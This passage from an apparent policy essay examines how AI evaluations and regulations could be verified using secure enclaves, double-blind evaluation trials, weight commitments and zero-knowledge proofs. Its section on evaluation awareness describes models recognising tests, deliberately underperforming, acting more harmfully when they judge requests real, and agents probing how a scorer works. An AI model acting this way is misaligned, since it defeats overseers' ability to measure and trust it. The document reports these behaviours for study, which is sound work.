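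That is 48 times the price, but a test is a small job. If each of 600 questions and its answer used 1,000 tokens in total, running the test in the enclave would cost about $35 and take nearly four days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

They also suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score more credible, because a forger would have to break the particular enclave a reader trusts, but it makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave would leak the weights and the questions.

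OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the program PySyft for working with data that users cannot see, has tried the approach with real institutions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study the video platform Dailymotion's viewing data without seeing the data.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test program using invented data in the same format. Both organisations then read and signed the program before it could run on the real files in an Nvidia H100 enclave.

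The signing protects the secrets as much as the hardware does, because an enclave runs whatever program the parties load into it, and a program that printed the weights would reveal them. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the GPU enclave at under 5 percent.

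OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the 2024 trial missed the main goal because neither side had a real secret to protect. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced pilots in which both sides had real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilots, describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used private prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

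This is the strongest practical evidence so far that an evaluator and a company can both keep their secrets, but I have two reservations. Google owned the machines as well as the model, so the evaluators' questions were safe only if nobody at Google mounted the sort of physical attack on enclaves described earlier. Flash Lite is also a small model, and was over a year old at the time. Larger models run on many GPUs at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

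Other governments' testers may do the same. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined to develop evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and it intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

| Method | Hides weights from evaluator | Hides questions from developer | Shows outsiders the score is real | Cost | Who or what must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
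| Questions sent to the developer's service | Yes | No | No | Almost none | The developer |
| Weights sent to the evaluator | No | Yes | No | The evaluator's own GPUs | The evaluator |
| Proof of inference | Yes | No | Yes | 70 to 95 times the serving cost | The proof software and cryptography |
| Encrypted computation | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Very high | The cryptography, and the developer to run the right model |
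| Split computation | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | High, mostly traffic | The parties not to pool their shares |
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, to those who trust the chip maker | Under 5 percent on a GPU; 48 times in the prototype without one | The chip maker, the machine's operator and the approved program |

### From commitment to published score

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol can be combined with the certification section's rule that the developer commits first. Suppose a government institute wants to run 600 secret questions on an unreleased model.

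1. **The developer publishes a commitment C to the weights.** The institute and the public learn that the developer has fixed a model. They learn nothing about the weights.
2. **The institute publishes a commitment to its questions.** The developer and the public learn that the test is fixed too, but not what is in it. The institute can no longer change the questions after seeing the score.
3. **Both sides read and sign the test program.** The developer learns how the program will score the answers. The institute may learn the model's architecture, as the researcher in the 2024 trial did. Both learn exactly what the program will output, and to whom.
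4. **The enclave starts and creates an encryption key.** The chip signs a report that ties the key to the signed program. Both sides check the report, so they know that only this program can read what they send.
5. **The developer sends the encrypted weights and the institute the encrypted questions.** The program compares the files with the two commitments and stops if either differs. Whoever runs the machine sees encrypted files, their sizes and the time the job takes.
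6. **The program runs the test.** In Schnabl and colleagues' design, only one combined score comes out. The parties could also agree to let the institute read the answers, in which case it learns as much about the model as an ordinary customer would from 600 questions.
7. **The enclave signs the score with both commitments, and the parties publish the result in a public log.** Outsiders learn that the model behind C got this score on the committed questions. They cannot judge whether the questions were any good, and have to take the institute's word for it.
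8. **After release, customers check answers against C.** They can do this with a proof of inference, or with a second enclave that refuses to load any other weights. They learn that the institute's score belongs to the model answering them.

The developer never sees the questions, so the institute can reuse them on the next model. The institute should still limit and count the attempts, because a developer that could test a hundred slightly different models would learn something from the scores.

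In the last step, the commitment shows that the developer released the same model that the institute tested. But in government tests, the two models often differ on purpose. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or missing safeguards, so that evaluators can see the model's underlying capabilities. If the safeguard is a separate filter, the weights and the commitment stay the same. But if the developer trained the model to refuse, the version without refusals has different weights, and its score is tied to a model that no customer will use. The institute would then have to test both versions or say publicly how they are related.

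Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave to certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but only further testing can show whether the compressed model's score is a good guide to the original. In their experiment, the two models' scores differed by more than seven points.

### A model that recognises the test

All of these methods establish that the tested and released weights are identical. The same model can still behave differently in testing than in use if it can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

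In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked models to say which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models are now more than a year old, and stronger ones may well do better.

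A model that recognises a test may not act on it, but Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A modest ability to recognise tests could badly distort a score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model helps with 20 percent of the harmful requests it classifies as real and none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of test questions, its measured rate is 4 percent. If it also mistakes 10 percent of real requests for tests, its rate in use is 18 percent. The enclave's signature on the 4 percent result would still be genuine, and every later proof of inference would still match the commitment.

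Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model can still recognise from their style that it is being tested. The agents in the July evaluation at OpenAI also tried to find out how the scorer worked.

Evaluators have a more general version of the same worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make results informative about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same report that tests become less accurate as they move from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents.

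Enclaves may eventually help evaluators detect when a model has noticed that it is being tested, although proofs of inference do not help with this. In the 2024 trial, the evaluator could submit any Python program for approval, but the participants only used this to run the model on questions. A program could also examine the model's activations for signs that the model has noticed the test, without giving the evaluator the weights. The developer would have to approve that program, and researchers would first have to know which signs to look for.

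## Proofs in regulation and international agreements

Some policy writers want governments to use cryptographic proofs to enforce AI laws or treaties. They disagree widely about how much the proofs can do and how soon.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way for an outside auditor to check how a company trained a large model. They estimate that a working version could exist within about 36 months. They want it ready before treaty negotiations begin, because states have rarely trusted agreements that nobody could verify.

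Scaramuzza and colleagues claim less than the title of their paper, *Show Me You Comply*, suggests. In a revised version, they write that proofs shift the need for trust to the cryptography and to the link between a proof and the approved files, rather than removing it.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a workshop that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a security conference. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for the largest models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years, but notes that proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference.

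*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is the most sceptical. It rates 20 ways of governing AI models while people use them, such as access controls, output filters and enclaves. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell. The paper labels zero-knowledge proofs "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years of work, and none of the four vendors surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered them. Anthropic published FlashProve two months after the paper, so a prototype for a large model now exists, but not a product.

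Ansari also rates each method against twelve types of adversary, from an ordinary user to a state that runs its own models, and rates proofs adequate against none of them. This is weak evidence about the cryptography, because Ansari marks proofs down for not being on the market. But Ansari rates enclaves as if vendors offered them through their model services, although no surveyed vendor did, and finds them adequate against two adversaries and partly effective against six. The ratings are also mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

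### Legal duties, one at a time

The EU's AI Act is the main example of a law that requires evidence about AI systems. It will impose duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants. A proof can help with a duty only to the extent that someone can write that duty as a computation.

| Duty | What a proof could certify | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
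| State how accurate the system is | The committed model's score on a given dataset | Whether the dataset resembles real use |
| Record events automatically | A logged output came from the committed model | Whether the log leaves anything out |
| Train on relevant, representative data | The committed data has a stated property, such as an equal number of men and women | Which properties matter, and whether the data is genuine |
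| Manage risks throughout the system's life | A listed test ran and gave a stated result | Which risks exist, and whether the tests address them |
| Let people oversee and stop the system | The holder of a certain key approved an output | Whether that person understood the output and felt free to reject it |
| Keep adequate technical documentation | Nobody has changed the file since a certain date | Whether the file is true and complete |

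Risk management is hard to write as a computation because nobody has a complete list of risks. The lender that penalised one district could prove that it ran 40 fairness tests, but to manage the risk, somebody at the company had to suspect that the district was a proxy for race and ask for another test.

Records of human oversight are ambiguous. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. A panel of people makes the final decision and logs its disagreements with the model. Suppose the log shows that the panel agreed with the model on all 1,000 proposals. Even if every entry is genuine, the model may be excellent or the panel may have stopped reading, so an auditor should interview the panel.

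Scaramuzza and colleagues work through the case best suited to proofs. A bank must show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the declared model, but may not reveal the model. The bank proves the model's scores on a dataset that the regulator has approved. The software returns "compliant" if the declared model produced the output, but this is only one item on the auditor's checklist. The researchers' evaluation covers only whether the model ran correctly, and they call the broader goal of governing a model throughout its life "aspirational".

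The technique is practical for a bank. The test model for credit data had about 7,800 weights, and one proof took 0.7 seconds on a desktop computer. Proofs for image classifiers with up to 3.5 million weights took just under eight seconds. The bank would still have to check that converting the model to integers does not change whether any applicant is approved.

Existing audit laws show the same division between what a computer can check and what it cannot. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use to screen candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the loan applicants in the earlier example had been job candidates, the ratio would be 33 percent divided by 95 percent, or 0.35. A proof could certify that ratio for a committed model and dataset without revealing either. The city requires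 employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the proof would not show whether 0.35 is acceptable.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to the public. Platforms must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. A zero-knowledge proof would be a poor substitute for this audit because it can only show that a statement specified in advance is true.

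### Serving only approved models

"Only approved models are served" is the kind of rule that suits a proof of inference best, and Anthropic lists it among the possible uses of FlashProve. Suppose a health ministry lets hospitals offer patients only chatbots that it has examined. It publishes a list L of the approved models' commitments, and every answer has to come with a proof of this statement:

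> I know weights W and randomness r such that C = Commit(W; r), C is on the list L, and y = M_W(x).

If C is public, anyone can look it up on the list. A provider that wants to hide which approved model it uses can keep C secret and prove that it is on the list. To allow this, the ministry arranges the commitments in a tree of hashes and publishes the top hash. With 1,000 approved models, the prover shows, inside the proof, that ten hashing steps lead from C to the top hash. The patient learns that some approved model answered, but she can no longer check that it was the one the hospital advertised.

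The proof is only as good as the list, so it matters who can add to the list. The grant agency in Bicakci's system publishes a signed manifest with the fingerprints of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. The manifest goes into a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so the agency cannot secretly change the rules after an applicant complains. Including the prompt also rules out the hidden instructions discussed earlier. Bicakci's system uses enclaves, but a list for zero-knowledge proofs would need the same protection.

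Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the model also keeps the manifest. An agency that had deployed the wrong model could simply approve it. The log would show when that happened, but nobody would have a duty to object. Bicakci therefore prefers an independent custodian, such as a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations. For the same reason, a ministry that runs hospitals should not keep the manifest for their chatbots. An independent custodian can still approve a bad model, and Bicakci stresses that an attested evaluation can be consistently poor.

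Keeping the list up to date is also difficult. In the system of Scaramuzza and colleagues, any change to the weights, the calibration or the compiled circuit breaks the link to the approved version. A provider that updates its chatbot every week would need 52 approvals a year. If the custodian examines each update thoroughly, patients wait for corrections to dangerous errors. If it approves small changes with little examination, they can add up to a large change over a year that was never properly examined. The custodian could approve a category such as "minor updates", but a fingerprint doesn't show whether an update is minor or major.

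The ministry must also be able to withdraw approval. If it removes a dangerous model from the approved list at noon, an answer from that model at one o'clock should fail verification, so the statement being proved has to specify the current version of the list. Old proofs remain useful because they show which patients received answers from the withdrawn model.

Somebody then has to check the proofs. A patient's app could do so automatically, and the ministry could check a random sample. The law also has to treat a missing proof as a violation. Otherwise a hospital could prove facts about the approved model on request while using a different model with patients. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap", because their proofs cover a set of approved files but not the service that customers use. They suggest closing the gap with an enclave that attests to the running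 service, a signed log of every model the servers load, or a chain of hashes that ties every answer to the approved files.

### Activity that nobody declares

Even a proof for every registered answer leaves a larger gap, because a company can also give answers through a service it hasn't registered. Suppose it gives ten million answers a day through its registered service and another million through an unregistered one that runs an unapproved model. The ministry could check all ten million proofs and find nothing wrong.

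Random sampling doesn't help either, because the unregistered answers are never in the draw, however many checks the ministry makes.

Proofs enforce the rule well when it protects the person receiving the answer. A patient who expected an approved chatbot and received an answer without a proof has good reason to report the unregistered service. Enforcement is poor when the provider and customer both want to break the rule, because a customer who sought out an unapproved model, perhaps for its lack of safeguards, will not report the provider.

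States can avoid such rules most easily. Ansari finds 17 of the 20 methods inadequate and none fully adequate against a state that deploys models itself, mainly because the state can run the models on its own computers, where no cloud company's records, filters or limits apply. For the same reason, the rules don't reach a person running a downloaded model on a laptop.

A proof of inference resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Those checks did not reveal a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted rules that gave it more ways to look for undeclared work, including environmental samples that can reveal traces of nuclear material.

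The nearest equivalent of environmental sampling for AI may be sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption or other physical signals. According to the summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, these measurements are noisy and coarse, which can be an advantage where states worry about leaking secrets. The summary also states that reports from trusted hardware in a data centre that an adversary controls are probably not enough on their own against a state. An inspector could combine the two types of evidence. If a company's proofs accounted for the work of 6,000 chips and its power use suggested 10,000, the inspector would have a reason to visit.

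### Verifying a training run

Governments have mostly based their rules for the most powerful models on the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement depends on companies' own reports.

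They also quote the doubts of earlier researchers. Shavit wrote that zero-knowledge techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs. Baker and colleagues estimated that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive and would reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept both assessments for existing systems and propose to avoid the cost by proving only a sample of the work:

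1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its architecture, training data and initial weights.
2. During training, its computers hash selected intermediate results at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor record hashes of the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. For each one, the company reloads the stored weights, runs the step again and feeds the intermediate results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine.
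4. The virtual machine checks that these results match the published hashes, and that a random selection of the calculations is correct.

The company makes all the records except those from the auditor's devices. Without these devices, it could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place and use its chips for something else. However, the devices cannot detect traffic between chips inside one machine, so some of the work is not monitored.

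The system could also enforce a limit on computing. The company would prove at each sampled step that its running total was still below the limit. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so under a limit of 10^25 its developers could have produced valid proofs for only the first 26 percent of the run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, which they describe as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate. The comparison is unfair because the earlier estimate was for the cost of proofs, while the 2 to 10 percent covers only making the training repeatable, hashing and storage. Most of the new estimate is based on a test of repeatable training on a model with 7 billion weights, and nobody has yet measured the complete system at any size.

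Storage also limits which training steps the auditor can check. One copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB, so under the proposal the company keeps only the copies from the last 100 steps, or 81 TB. For the auditor to check an older step, the company would have to keep every copy, which would take 810 PB for a million steps, or repeat the training exactly from an earlier checkpoint.

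The proposal lists 13 open problems and does not cover two of the most important types of training, mixture-of-experts training and reinforcement learning after the main run. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models, so a government could not get proofs of both training and inference for the same model, even if both systems worked as described. The 36-month estimate therefore looks optimistic, but the idea of proving sampled steps and tying them to an outside record is sound and answers the strongest objection about cost.

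A proved total may also be a poorer guide to capability than the thresholds require. Ansari gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each answer or reasons for longer. A company that trained such a model could correctly prove that it had stayed far below the limit.

### Agreements to slow down

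Proofs could also support rules on the pace of AI development. According to the workshop summary, OpenAI has suggested a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures", and leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would prefer to slow down together. In such a slowdown, each company would want credible evidence that its competitors had limited their riskiest work.

Proofs like those described above could support a limit on declared training runs. A pause on training is harder to prove because a company has to show that something did not happen. Proofs about the chatbot it is still running do not show whether it is also training a model elsewhere.

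One partial answer is to require proof that machines have no spare memory for other work. Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND proposed at the workshop that verification be based on tests of a machine's memory or on cryptographic proofs that its operator has erased it. In a simple version, the inspector fills the memory with random data and asks for it back. If a group of machines has 20 TB of memory and correctly returns 19.9 TB, the remaining 0.1 TB is far too small for a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits each. The operator could still copy the model elsewhere before the test and back afterwards, so the inspector would also have to control the connections. A data centre that the inspector doesn't know about would also escape this test.

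### Regulators and exaggerated claims

Regulators have already punished companies for exaggerating what their AI does. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in its AI-driven investment process when it did not. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. The commission said independent testing found the detector 53 percent accurate on general text.

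Neither case involved a cryptographic proof, but each suggests what a proof would have changed. If Delphia's clients had demanded a proof that its model was trained on committed data containing their records, the company could not have produced one without training on those records. The clients would still have needed evidence that the resulting model guided the investments.

A proof would have helped Workado's customers less. The commission alleged that the company had developed its detector on academic writing, so a valid certificate of high accuracy on academic texts could still have misled someone who wanted to check a blog post.

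Under US advertising law, a company is expected to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, and an advertisement is judged by the overall impression it leaves. A company that advertised its chatbot as "provably safe" would therefore need more than proofs of inference to support the claim, and a regulator could ask to see its evidence.
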